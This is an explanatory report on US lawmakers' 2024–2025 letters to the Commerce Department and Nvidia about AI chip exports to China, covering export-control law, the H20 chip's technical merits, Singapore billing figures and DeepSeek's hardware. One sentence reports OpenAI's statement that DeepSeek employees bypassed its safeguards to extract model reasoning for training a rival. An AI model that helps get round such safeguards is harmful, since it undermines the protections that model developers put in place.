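# Congressional letters to Nvidia and the Commerce Department on AI chip sales to China, 2024 to 2025

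## The export controls, the letters and the legal power behind them

In 2024 and 2025, members of the US Congress wrote more than a dozen letters to the Commerce Department and Nvidia about AI chips reaching China. Nvidia, a California company, designs the processors that run most advanced AI systems, and the US government has restricted its sales to China since 2022. Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who has chaired the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party (the Select Committee) since 2024, wrote several of the letters. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the ranking member (senior minority-party member) of the Senate Banking Committee, wrote several more. The writers asked how the government would license Nvidia's H20 chip, who was buying Nvidia's chips through Singapore, and how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had got its hardware.

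### How the chip controls work

An export control is a government rule that forbids sending certain goods or technology abroad, or requires permission for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). BIS restricts some goods by what they can do, so a chip above a set level of performance needs a licence for export to China. It also restricts exports by buyer, through an Entity List of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. BIS's stated policy is to refuse licences for many of these organisations, but it reportedly licensed more than $25 billion of exports to listed firms in the first three months of 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

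The first limits on AI chips date from October 2022 and covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its best. BIS based the limits partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and set the threshold at 600 gigabytes a second. This speed matters because training a large model (building it from data) means spreading the work over thousands of chips that keep passing results to each other. Nvidia responded by cutting the speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service, and offered the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek later used the H800 for its language model.

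In July 2023 Mike Gallagher, Moolenaar's predecessor as chair, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Select Committee's ranking Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They wanted the 600-gigabyte threshold set low enough "to prevent clever engineering that bypasses the regulations", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Urge Commerce to Tighten China Chip Controls*, and wanted BIS to deal with Chinese firms that rented computing power through the cloud. BIS was already revising the rule when their letter arrived, so it is hard to credit them with the changes that followed.

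On 17 October 2023, BIS changed its criteria to a chip's total processing performance, roughly how much arithmetic it can do in a second, and its performance density, which is that figure relative to the chip's area. The new criteria restricted the A800 and H800. According to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the think tank CSIS, BIS explained that the old limits had let China have chips that trained models almost as well as the best. In *All In*, the research firm Rhodium Group interpreted the package as a warning to chip designers not to build for the Chinese market at all, because "The rules will catch up."

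In November 2023 Nvidia announced three more chips for China, the most important of which was the H20. The H20 is an H100 with fewer computing cores, so it performs fewer calculations per second, but it has high-bandwidth memory. This makes it well suited to inference, the running of a finished model to produce answers, where fetching data from memory often takes longer than the calculations. Throughout 2024 Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence.

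In April 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China. Under a licence requirement, the exporter applies and BIS approves or refuses. The outcome depends largely on BIS's review policy. A "presumption of denial" means that the applicant should expect a refusal, although BIS made clear in its October 2023 rules that it could still approve individual cases. If BIS grants no licences, the requirement works as a ban, and if it starts granting them, trade resumes without any change to the regulation. Both happened with the H20 within months, as BIS approved sales that summer. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) described the chip as "previously banned from sale to China", although the rule had only required a licence and was a ban only in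 effect.

Sales through other countries are harder to police. Diversion, the moving of goods to a buyer, country or use other than the declared one, can happen several resales after Nvidia has been paid. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licence requirements for advanced chips. The rule exempted 18 partner countries, capped total computing power for most others, and applied a presumption of denial to China, Russia and North Korea. The Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding the rule. BIS expects exporters to look out for warning signs, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a company's liability for where its goods end up depends on what it knew. A firm that sells in good faith to a reseller in Singapore may not have broken any rule even if the chips turn up in Shenzhen. This is one reason lawmakers cared so much about Nvidia's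 own records.

### What a letter can compel

A letter from a member of Congress is a request and compels nothing by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) states that individual lawmakers have no power to subpoena anyone. Committees still get much of their information through requests, since an agency that ignores Congress may have its budget and freedom reduced the following year. Nvidia doesn't depend on Congress for its budget, but it has many reasons to stay on good terms with lawmakers. In 1927, however, the Supreme Court observed that "mere requests for such information often are unavailing".

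A subpoena legally requires a company or official to hand over documents or testify. Committees have different rules for issuing one, which the law firm Covington compared in *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025). The chair of the Select Committee can issue a subpoena alone, while the chair of Senate Banking needs the ranking member's agreement or a majority vote. Moolenaar could therefore follow an unanswered letter with a subpoena on his own authority, but Warren could not. If the recipient refused to comply, even Moolenaar's subpoena would be slow to enforce, because only the full House can authorise enforcement.

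Warren can also use ECRA, which requires Commerce to share export-control information with Congress. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, any information obtained under the export regulations, including licence applications, "shall be made available" to a committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" upon "the request of the chairman or ranking minority member". The ranking member can make this request without anyone's consent. Warren invoked the provision by name in July 2026, and the key words her office quoted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026) match the statute.

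The provision covers information that Commerce has "obtained", which clearly includes licence applications and evidence from investigations. It is much less clear whether it covers an internal memo on why BIS approved a sale, and lawmakers sought that kind of explanation in many of the 2025 letters. The provision sets no deadline or penalty and does not define "appropriate jurisdiction". The next section of the law, on changes to the export regulations, requires the President to notify two committees in advance, Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs. The Select Committee is not one of them, so Moolenaar's claim to use the provision looks weaker than Warren's, even though he holds the stronger power of subpoena.

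Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the provision works, because a committee that receives confidential information from Commerce may not publish it unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be against the national interest. If a committee publishes nothing after a letter, that is therefore only weak evidence that Commerce gave it nothing.

None of this binds Nvidia. When Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi demanded customer records from the company in April 2025, they were asking for voluntary cooperation, though the chair had the power to issue a subpoena. Lawmakers could also get the records through Commerce. Section 4820 also lets the department inspect the books of any company subject to the controls, and subpoena them if necessary. A ranking member of a committee with jurisdiction can then request what Commerce has collected, but Commerce decides whether to collect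 it.

### The letters of 2024

On 8 July 2024 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wrote to Raimondo about smuggling. In the passages released by Senator John Kennedy's office (2024), he quoted a press report that more than 70 distributors were openly advertising what they "purport to be" Nvidia's restricted chips. Many claimed to have dozens each month, took orders in advance and promised delivery within weeks. Kennedy asked for an update by 8 August on Commerce's countermeasures.

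A Commerce spokesperson replied the next day that the department had the letter and would "respond through the appropriate channels", while Nvidia declined to comment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senator Presses Commerce to Address China's Evasion of Chip Controls*. At a Senate Banking hearing later that month, Kennedy asked Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, "How come we're allowing them to be sold to China?", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China's Evasion of Chip Controls Is ‘Disturbing,’ Senator Says* (2024). The chips he meant already could not be sold to China without a licence, and his complaint was about enforcement.

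Senator Marco Rubio of Florida raised the same issue on 3 September. *Rubio Letter to Secretary Raimondo re. Semiconductor Export Control Loopholes* (Rubio, 2024) described the 70 distributors as entities that import thousands of Nvidia's chips a year and pass them to buyers tied to the Chinese military, a much stronger claim than the words Kennedy had quoted. Rubio also used a second newspaper report, which cited procurement documents suggesting that more than a dozen Chinese entities, some with military connections, had bought restricted chips. He asked BIS to adopt a presumption of denial for every application to send critical technology to any entity in China, and pointed out that ECRA already gave Raimondo the authority. This might well have tightened licensing, but it would probably have done little about smugglers, who do not apply for licences.

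The Select Committee's two letters that autumn were about China's ability to make its own chips. On 16 October, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote to Raimondo about Huawei, the Chinese technology company, which they accused of getting round US restrictions through a hidden network of chip factories. The House Select Committee on China's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Urging Action Against Huawei's Clandestine Chip Network* (2024) named three firms missing from the Entity List: Pengxinxu, SwaySure and Qingdao SiEn. They argued that SwaySure and Pengxinxu posed the same risk as PXW Semiconductor, which BIS had listed in 2022 because it might divert goods to a listed party. SwaySure had the same state-owned parent in Shenzhen as PXW, and Pengxinxu was believed to have it too. They asked Commerce to act quickly to keep American chipmaking equipment out of the network.

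BIS issued a new rule on 2 December, less than seven weeks after the letter, and put some of Huawei's facilities on the list. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had mentioned drawn-out negotiations with allies on the subject, so the work was under way before they wrote, and the timing makes their letter look more influential than it was.

Moolenaar was not satisfied in any case. His reply of 4 December, published by the House Select Committee on China (2024), went out under his name alone. He welcomed the listing of Qingdao SiEn under a presumption of denial and then objected that SwaySure and Pengxinxu had received carve-outs for certain types of US technology. He had found other gaps:

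- BIS had set different licensing policies for different plants of SMIC, a large Chinese chipmaker, so that its Beijing plant faced a presumption of denial while its Shanghai plant could still get equipment for an older size of wafer.
- ChangXin Memory Technologies was still off the list, although Moolenaar expected it to become a leader in the high-bandwidth memory that BIS had just restricted.
- Suppliers could still ship to a listed factory with a bridge or tunnel to an unlisted one, and SMIC had reportedly joined two of its facilities in this way.

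The SMIC bridge is the most telling of these examples because it undermines the practice of licensing each building separately. Moolenaar's suggestion that industry influence explained the gaps rested on press reports and is much harder to check. He asked Raimondo to close the loopholes in her remaining weeks in office and to preserve all documents about the rule so that the incoming administration could look for more loopholes.

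No known letter from 2024 mentions the H20. Kennedy and Rubio were worried about chips that BIS had already restricted, and the Select Committee was worried about chipmaking equipment. The H20 was legal to sell, and nobody asked Commerce to change that in the known correspondence from that year.

### The main letters of 2024 and 2025

That changed after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. In April, Warren raised the H20 with Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to Lutnick*. The decision to let sales resume prompted several letters in July. On 28 July, five Democratic senators called on Lutnick to reverse it (Combs, 2025, *Nvidia defends H20 GPU sales to China amid criticism from Democratic senators*). House Democrats made the same appeal in *Letter to Commerce Dept re Export Controls* (House Select Committee on China Democrats, 2025). Senator Jeanne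 Shaheen asked what the United States had got in return, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025).

By December the argument had moved on to the H200, a stronger chip that Nvidia had not made for the Chinese market. The South China Morning Post reported that Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, the ranking member of House Foreign Affairs, had asked Commerce for every application to export it to Chinese companies. Their request fits ECRA best of all those in the table because it came from the ranking members of the two committees named in the law and asked for licence applications, which the law expressly mentions.

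| Date | Signers | Recipient | Chief request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2024 | Kennedy | Raimondo, Commerce | Update on efforts against chip smuggling |
| 3 September 2024 | Rubio | Raimondo, Commerce | Presumption of denial for all of China |
| 16 October 2024 | Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi | Raimondo, Commerce | Keep US equipment from Huawei's chip network |
| 4 December 2024 | Moolenaar | Raimondo, Commerce | Close loopholes in the new rule; keep documents |
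| 30 January 2025 | Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi | Mike Waltz, National Security Adviser | Tighten controls on chips critical to China's AI |
| 3 February 2025 | Warren, Josh Hawley | Lutnick, then nominee for Commerce | Strengthen chip controls |
| April 2025 | Warren | Lutnick, Commerce | Restrict the H20 |
| April 2025 | Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi | Nvidia | Records on Asian customers and DeepSeek |
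| 28 May 2025 | Jim Banks, Warren | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Answers on a planned Shanghai research centre |
| 18 July 2025 | Moolenaar | Lutnick, Commerce | Briefing on H20 licences |
| 28 July 2025 | Schumer, Warren, Reed, Warner, Coons | Lutnick, Commerce | Reverse the H20 decision |
| Late July 2025 | Krishnamoorthi and other House Democrats | Commerce | Reverse the H20 decision |
| Late July 2025 | Shaheen | Lutnick, Commerce | What the US obtained in return for H20 sales |
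| 3 December 2025 | Warren | Lutnick, Commerce | Concern over possible H200 exports |
| December 2025 | Warren, Meeks | Commerce | All H200 applications; notice of approvals in 48 hours |

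## The technical and market evidence on the H20

BIS wrote its chip controls mainly with training in mind, and the first letters of 2025 asked the government to consider inference as well. In a letter dated 29 January, which the House Select Committee on China released a day later, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, to consider controls on the H20 and other chips designed for inference. Warren and Hawley argued more strongly in a 3 February letter to Lutnick, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. They wrote that computing power for deploying AI mattered at least as much as computing power for training it. They also argued that China's access to the H20 would determine how fast it could put AI into its military and its surveillance system.

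### Why inference chips came to matter

Until recently, developers improved their models largely by training them with more computing power. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* explains that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also improve when they compute for longer while answering. They work through many intermediate steps, so each question uses far more inference than it used to. *The H20 Problem*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, points out that developers now need inference to build models too, both to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the good ones.

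A language model answers in two stages, which Epoch AI describes in a study of Huawei's chips. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's learned numbers from memory again for each token. Decode speed therefore depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read per second. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. If a model takes up 80 gigabytes and the chip must read all of it for every token, an H20 can read it at most 50 times a second, however fast its arithmetic is.

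According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's processing power, yet the Institute for Progress puts it 20% ahead of the restricted H100 at inference. The 20% figure comes from one industry analysis from November 2023. Twenty former officials and policy experts repeated it in a 28 July letter to Lutnick (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025), but they cited the Institute for Progress, one of whose authors signed the letter. The claim is plausible, but it has less independent support than the number of people making it suggests.

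Leicht made the best argument against a ban in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*. He argued that a country that can import only H20s cannot build a competitive frontier model, so the chip is for deployment, not development. He added that banning it would suggest to China that the United States now wanted to hold back its growth in general. But Chinese firms had already bought H800s for training, and every H20 they added for inference left more of the H800s free.

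In her letter of 15 April (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), Warren made what is probably the hardest technical point to answer. In December 2024 BIS barred exports of high-bandwidth memory to China as a separate component, but it did not restrict the H20, which comes with 96 gigabytes of that memory. The Institute for Progress proposed closing the gap by restricting any data-centre chip packaged with memory that BIS would restrict by itself. The licence requirement that the government imposed in April 2025 took a similar approach. According to Nvidia's regulatory filing, it covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

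### The supercomputer calculation

Moolenaar's letter of 18 July (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025) is the most technical of the group. He told Lutnick there was growing evidence that Chinese companies were using H20s to build supercomputers, which US rules forbid. His example was Tencent, which had reportedly trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. He wrote that the project "almost certainly used" clusters of more than 200 petaflops, or roughly 4,550 H20s.

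BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit) or 200 in single precision (32-bit), within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second. Dividing the single-precision threshold of 200,000 teraflops by 4,550 chips gives about 44 teraflops per chip, which matches the H20's listed speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

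Oddly, the source Moolenaar cited for the claim has a different number. The Institute for Progress used the H20's speed in TF32, a format for AI work that keeps the range of a 32-bit number but drops much of its precision. The choice of format changes the answer a great deal:

| Format | H20 speed (teraflops) | H20s needed to reach the legal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision (FP64) | 1 | 100,000 |
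| Single precision (FP32) | 44 | about 4,550 |
| TF32 | 74 | about 2,700 |

Space is not much of an obstacle under either of the last two. The Institute for Progress estimated that 2,700 H20s would fill about 15,300 cubic feet, including aisles. At the same density, 4,550 would fill about 25,700 cubic feet, still well under the limit.

Moolenaar had the threshold right, but his claim about Tencent is weaker, and his own threshold weakens it further. Using the reported size of the training run, 3.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, the Institute for Progress worked out that Tencent would have needed between four and nine months with fewer than 2,700 chips, depending on how efficiently it used them. DeepSeek had trained a model of similar size in less than two months, so the Institute concluded that Tencent had probably used a bigger cluster. But if the limit is 4,550 chips, the same calculation gives between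 two and five months, and a cluster just inside the legal limit begins to look feasible. The evidence that Tencent used H20s at all comes largely from a code repository whose instructions cover only fine-tuning, as the Institute acknowledged. Moolenaar's claim would have been fair if it had said "quite possibly" instead of "almost certainly".

The size of the new orders is better evidence. By the think tank's count, the Chinese buyers would have had to spread their chips over nearly 500 separate clusters to stay below the TF32 threshold. Under Moolenaar's threshold, they would still have needed nearly 300. Companies rarely build like that, since large clusters are more efficient. The government had already accepted the general worry by then. According to Nvidia's April filing, the official reason for the licence requirement was the risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer, not a finding that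 anyone had broken the rule.

### The $16 billion of orders

Warren's April letter centred on those orders. She wrote that Chinese technology companies including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or "over a million chips", far more than China could make for itself. Her number was on the cautious side, since a million chips for $16 billion works out to $16,000 each. Wccftech reported a price of around $12,000, at which $16 billion would buy about 1.33 million chips, the figure the Institute for Progress used.

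Nvidia's accounts also make the total believable. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April, or about 380,000 chips at $12,000 each. Orders of $16 billion would equal about three and a half quarters of sales at that rate. But these were orders, not completed sales, and the total came from a single news report.

Warren also argued that Nvidia was serving China at the expense of American start-ups, at a time when even OpenAI could not get enough chips. The twenty experts made the same case in July, arguing that H20s use many of the same components and packaging plants as the Blackwell chips that American companies were queuing for. The argument is persuasive for future production but much less so for chips already made. When the licence requirement came in, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that exceeded the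 remaining demand. It would probably not have done so if American customers had been eager to take the chips.

### Which chips to compare

The administration compared the H20 with other American chips when it defended the resumption of sales. Lutnick said on CNBC on 15 July, "I think fourth best is where we've come out" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*).

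Moolenaar replied that this was "the wrong comparison". The controls exist to slow China's military AI, so the H20 should be compared with the chips that Chinese companies can get at home in useful numbers. He was right, because a chip that American firms no longer want may still be a large improvement for a buyer with nothing better.

He described the gap less carefully. He wrote that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, above all in memory, but the H20 had a real lead only in inference. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had 128 gigabytes of memory to the H20's 96, though Epoch AI's figures imply that its bandwidth was lower, at 3.2 terabytes a second against the H20's 4.0. On paper, the 910C was also several times faster at raw arithmetic, close to the H100. In practice, however, the Institute for Progress put the 910C at about 60% of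 the H100's speed at inference, which would make the H20 about twice as fast as Huawei's chip at that task.

The rest of Moolenaar's argument was about quantity. He cited an estimate by Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. He did not mention Kessler's accompanying warning. Bloomberg's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that Kessler told Congress it was critical "not to have a false sense of security" because China was catching up quickly. Moolenaar compared Huawei's 200,000 chips with the 14 million that US companies were expected to deploy that year. Nvidia expected to make only four to five million in total, as McGuire notes, so the 14 million figure either includes many chips from other makers or is wrong.

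The estimate of 200,000 chips was much too low as a guide to what Huawei could sell. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to market data in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), and Epoch AI independently estimates 800,000. In December 2025, McGuire still treated 800,000 as a "very aggressive" assumption. Foreign parts explain much of the difference. A teardown of the 910C found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, and Huawei had stockpiled both. Moolenaar wrote in August that 200,000 was what Huawei could make "indigenously". The estimate may still be about right in that narrower sense, although a chip with a Taiwanese processor runs a model just as well as one without.

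Huawei has not closed the gap in total computing power, however. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. David Feith, a former National Security Council official who had signed the experts' letter, cited a lower estimate to the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), which was that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much computing power as the United States. China's industry looks bigger when measured by the number of chips. In *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*, DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, about 13% of the world market. Chinese chipmakers are mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which somewhat strengthens Warren's complaint about shipping it to China inside the H20.

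### The floating benchmark

Moolenaar wanted Commerce to base policy on his comparison. In July he proposed a "floating technical benchmark", set slightly above whatever Chinese companies could currently make. He gave the details in a letter of 25 August (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Each year the intelligence agencies would assess China's best chip in commercial production. BIS would then set limits on processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, so that American firms could sell chips that were only marginally better. A second limit would hold China's total computing power to 10% of America's. Chinese customers who rented chips through American cloud companies would face the same technical threshold.

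This is close to what Lutnick said he was doing. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* reported that he told CNBC the aim was "to keep one step ahead" of what China could build, so that China kept buying. He and Moolenaar disagreed less about the principle than about how good Chinese chips already were. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Huawei already had an equivalent to the H20, while Moolenaar thought Huawei was far from having one.

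The H20 might well have passed Moolenaar's own proposed test. In August he named the 910C as China's leading chip in both quality and quantity, and the H20 has 25% more memory bandwidth than the 910C but far less processing performance. To exclude the H20, BIS would have to disregard the 910C because of its foreign parts. Even then the exclusion would probably not last long, because Huawei planned to release a chip with the same bandwidth as the H20 in late 2026.

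The 10% limit also leaves out smuggled chips, because Moolenaar would have counted only China's own production and the chips sold to it. Feith cited an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025.

In the meantime, Moolenaar wanted to know how Commerce was deciding. His July letter asked for a briefing by 8 August on eight topics:

- the licensing policy for H20s, including any differences by end user or end use
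- how many H20s would go to China, and to whom
- why the policy had changed, and what was different since the ban
- how Commerce would keep the chips from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and other unauthorised users
- how much diverted H20s could improve the PLA's AI
- what Nvidia and BIS were doing to monitor compliance
- any applications under review to export other technology or services for advanced AI models
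- any further changes to export controls on AI

### Dependence, Huawei and the military

Nvidia and the administration argued that the H20 was old, but they also had a more ambitious argument for selling it. Developers who build on Nvidia's chips also build on its software, and switching is expensive, so keeping Chinese developers with Nvidia would leave Huawei with fewer customers. Lutnick wanted them "addicted to the American technology stack", and Sacks told an energy summit, "We don't want to create demand for Huawei," as Combs reported. Moolenaar answered that a ban would not shift demand to Huawei because Huawei could not make enough chips.

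Beijing's response undermined both arguments. OODA Loop's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* reports that Chinese authorities told technology companies to halt their H20 orders, and that Lutnick's remark about addiction had angered senior officials. McGuire thinks the refusal was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Whatever the motive, Chinese companies were unlikely to become dependent on a chip their government would not let them buy.

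Demand did move to Chinese suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, Nvidia claimed 95% of the Chinese market before the sanctions and had 55% in 2025, while Chinese vendors took 41%. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that by June 2026 Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, were set to dominate. Sacks could fairly point to this as evidence that restrictions help Huawei. Feith answered that China had also come to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones, which the United States had never restricted in a comparable way, and that its drive for self-reliance predated the chip controls. Local governments were also telling data centres to buy Chinese chips. Moolenaar was wrong to think that demand would stay with Nvidia, but permission to sell the H20 did not keep it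 there either.

Neither side offered much evidence on military use. Nvidia told Combs that the H20 "does not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that the US government had full visibility of every transaction. The first claim is very hard to believe because the H20 is a general-purpose chip. Seeing every sale also would not show the government what buyers run on the chips a year later, which is why Moolenaar asked about monitoring. The twenty experts wrote that they "fully expect" the PLA to use the H20, because China requires civilian technology to serve military needs, and they quoted a State Department claim that DeepSeek had willingly helped the Chinese military. None of them identified an H20 in a military system.

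### Controls as a bargaining chip

The Democrats also had a complaint that would stand even if the H20 were harmless. On 27 July, Krishnamoorthi and Meeks accused the administration of using export controls as leverage in tariff talks. Their letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025) quoted Lutnick as telling a reporter, "We put [the chips] in the trade deals with the magnets." China had restricted exports of the rare earths used in those magnets. Bessent had called the H20 controls "a negotiating chip".

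Krishnamoorthi and Meeks compared these remarks with Kessler's sworn testimony of 12 June. Meeks had asked him whether he had approved any controls to strengthen the administration's position in trade talks. Kessler said he had not, and that BIS imposed controls on the basis of national security and foreign policy. The two Democrats concluded that the administration had misled Congress either in April, when it called the H20 a threat, or in July. Their conclusion goes a little too far, because Kessler was talking about why BIS imposes controls, and officials can impose one for good security reasons and trade it away later. But that is hardly a better defence, since the officials would have given up a control they believed was protecting the country.

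They also objected to how Trump made the decision. The New York Times had reported that he decided by the end of an hour-long meeting with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. If so, he probably had not consulted the departments that normally review such decisions. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks wrote that they no longer had confidence in the process ECRA lays down.

The five Democratic senators followed with a letter on 28 July, the day a new round of trade talks with China opened in Stockholm. They complained that nobody had consulted Congress, and they also objected to sales of a comparable AMD chip, the MI308. "We shouldn't be trading away key technological advantages," they wrote (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration’s Decision*, 2025).

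A Commerce spokesperson told Combs that the Biden administration had let Nvidia sell the H20 freely to China and that Trump's was the first to require a licence. This was true, but it did not address the complaint about trade talks. The administration could have given a better answer by citing the law that Krishnamoorthi and Meeks quoted, which allows controls for foreign policy as well as national security, because a deal to secure rare earths could plausibly count as foreign policy. That argument would not explain why officials had described the H20 as a security risk three months earlier.

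## Sales figures and company records on Singapore and DeepSeek

On 16 April 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Nvidia for records showing who had bought its chips. Lawmakers could argue about the H20 using published specifications, but they needed the company's own records to identify the buyers.

### The April letter to Nvidia

The lawmakers wanted a list of every customer in China and Southeast Asia, 11 countries in all, that had bought at least 500 AI chips since the start of 2020. Claims Journal reports that they singled out Malaysia and Singapore and gave Nvidia until 30 April to respond. According to Shilov, the list had to include the buyer's name, the end user (the organisation that finally uses the chips), the types and quantities of chips, the dates of sale and the stated final destination. The lawmakers also requested all of Nvidia's communications with DeepSeek or related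 entities, and its contracts with any Chinese organisation under US restrictions.

They reasoned, as quoted in Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), that DeepSeek's success "suggests that loopholes or indirect channels may still exist". That inference is weak, because DeepSeek could have succeeded with chips it had bought lawfully. The request was sensible, but even a complete answer would have been limited, because a "stated" destination is whatever the buyer told Nvidia, and a smuggler would lie about it. The list would have been most useful as a starting point for investigators, who could have visited the addresses and counted the chips.

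### What the DeepSeek report found and what it repeated

The Select Committee published a report on DeepSeek the same day. Its new material included a written statement from OpenAI to the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, which can be used to train a rival model cheaply. The committee had also collected Chinese corporate filings on who controls DeepSeek.

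It had no such evidence on chips. The report by the House Select Committee on the CCP credits its main figure, at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, to the analytics firm SemiAnalysis. It describes "tens of thousands" of them as "currently restricted from export" to China. The word "currently" matters a great deal here, because most of these chips were legal to sell to China at some point:

| Chip | SemiAnalysis estimate | Sales to China without a licence |
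|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until August 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

DeepSeek could have acquired 50,000 of the 60,000 chips without anyone breaking a rule. Nvidia disclosed that the government imposed the A100 requirement on it in August 2022, before the October rule. Any violation would more likely involve the H100s, but the evidence on them is thin. SemiAnalysis, quoted in Asia Times, said it believes DeepSeek has access to about 10,000. Asia Times also cites a Reuters report in which three unnamed sources said that DeepSeek could still get H100s after the ban, but had obtained far fewer than 50,000 of Nvidia's high-end chips.

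The two parties presented the report differently. The Republican majority's release, House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), stated that DeepSeek had trained on material "unlawfully obtained" from American models. House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) added the word "likely". The Democrats also left out an item headed "Corporate Complicity", which accused Huang of ordering a chip designed to exploit loopholes. Designing a chip to stay under a legal limit is lawful, so "complicity" was a poor choice of word.

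### Billing addresses in Singapore

Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter. Its share for the financial year ending in January 2025 was about 18%, or just under $24 billion according to Newsio (2025), making it Nvidia's second-largest market. The committee noted that Singapore's share had been below 5% in early 2022 and had risen after the chip controls, while China's share fell from 25%. But chips physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue. The committee wrote that this raised the question of whether Chinese customers were arranging to divert chips sold through Singapore.

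Nvidia said its Singapore revenue is based on the billing address, which is often that of an American customer's subsidiary. It said the goods went to "other locations, including the United States and Taiwan, not to China".

The figures fit this explanation at least as well as they fit the committee's suspicion. If $24 billion was 18% of Nvidia's revenue, the 2% delivered to Singapore was about $2.7 billion, so customers billed there had more than $21 billion of goods delivered elsewhere. If smugglers had been bringing chips through Singapore on a huge scale, deliveries there should have been higher. But $2.7 billion would still buy many chips, and smugglers can divert shipments from Malaysia or Taiwan just as well.

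In August 2025 Nvidia added a stronger figure: 99% of the controlled data-centre revenue it billed in Singapore came from customers based in the United States. This makes it very unlikely that most of the Singapore revenue was disguised sales to China. It doesn't rule out smuggling, for three reasons:

- A US-based customer is often not the end user. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro are American companies that put Nvidia's chips into machines and sell them on.
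- The remaining 1% is not trivial. On $24 billion of annual billing it could be as much as $240 million.
- Nvidia was describing its sales in 2025, while the committee had asked about every year since 2020.

### The fraud case in Singapore

Singapore's police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people in early 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud. The committee's report instead says the men were charged with illegally exporting Nvidia chips to DeepSeek in violation of US export controls. The press had linked the case to Nvidia's chips, as the headline of the Reuters story in the committee's footnote shows. The committee also says the arrests came "immediately after" its January letter to Waltz, but they came about a month later, and nothing suggests that the letter prompted them.

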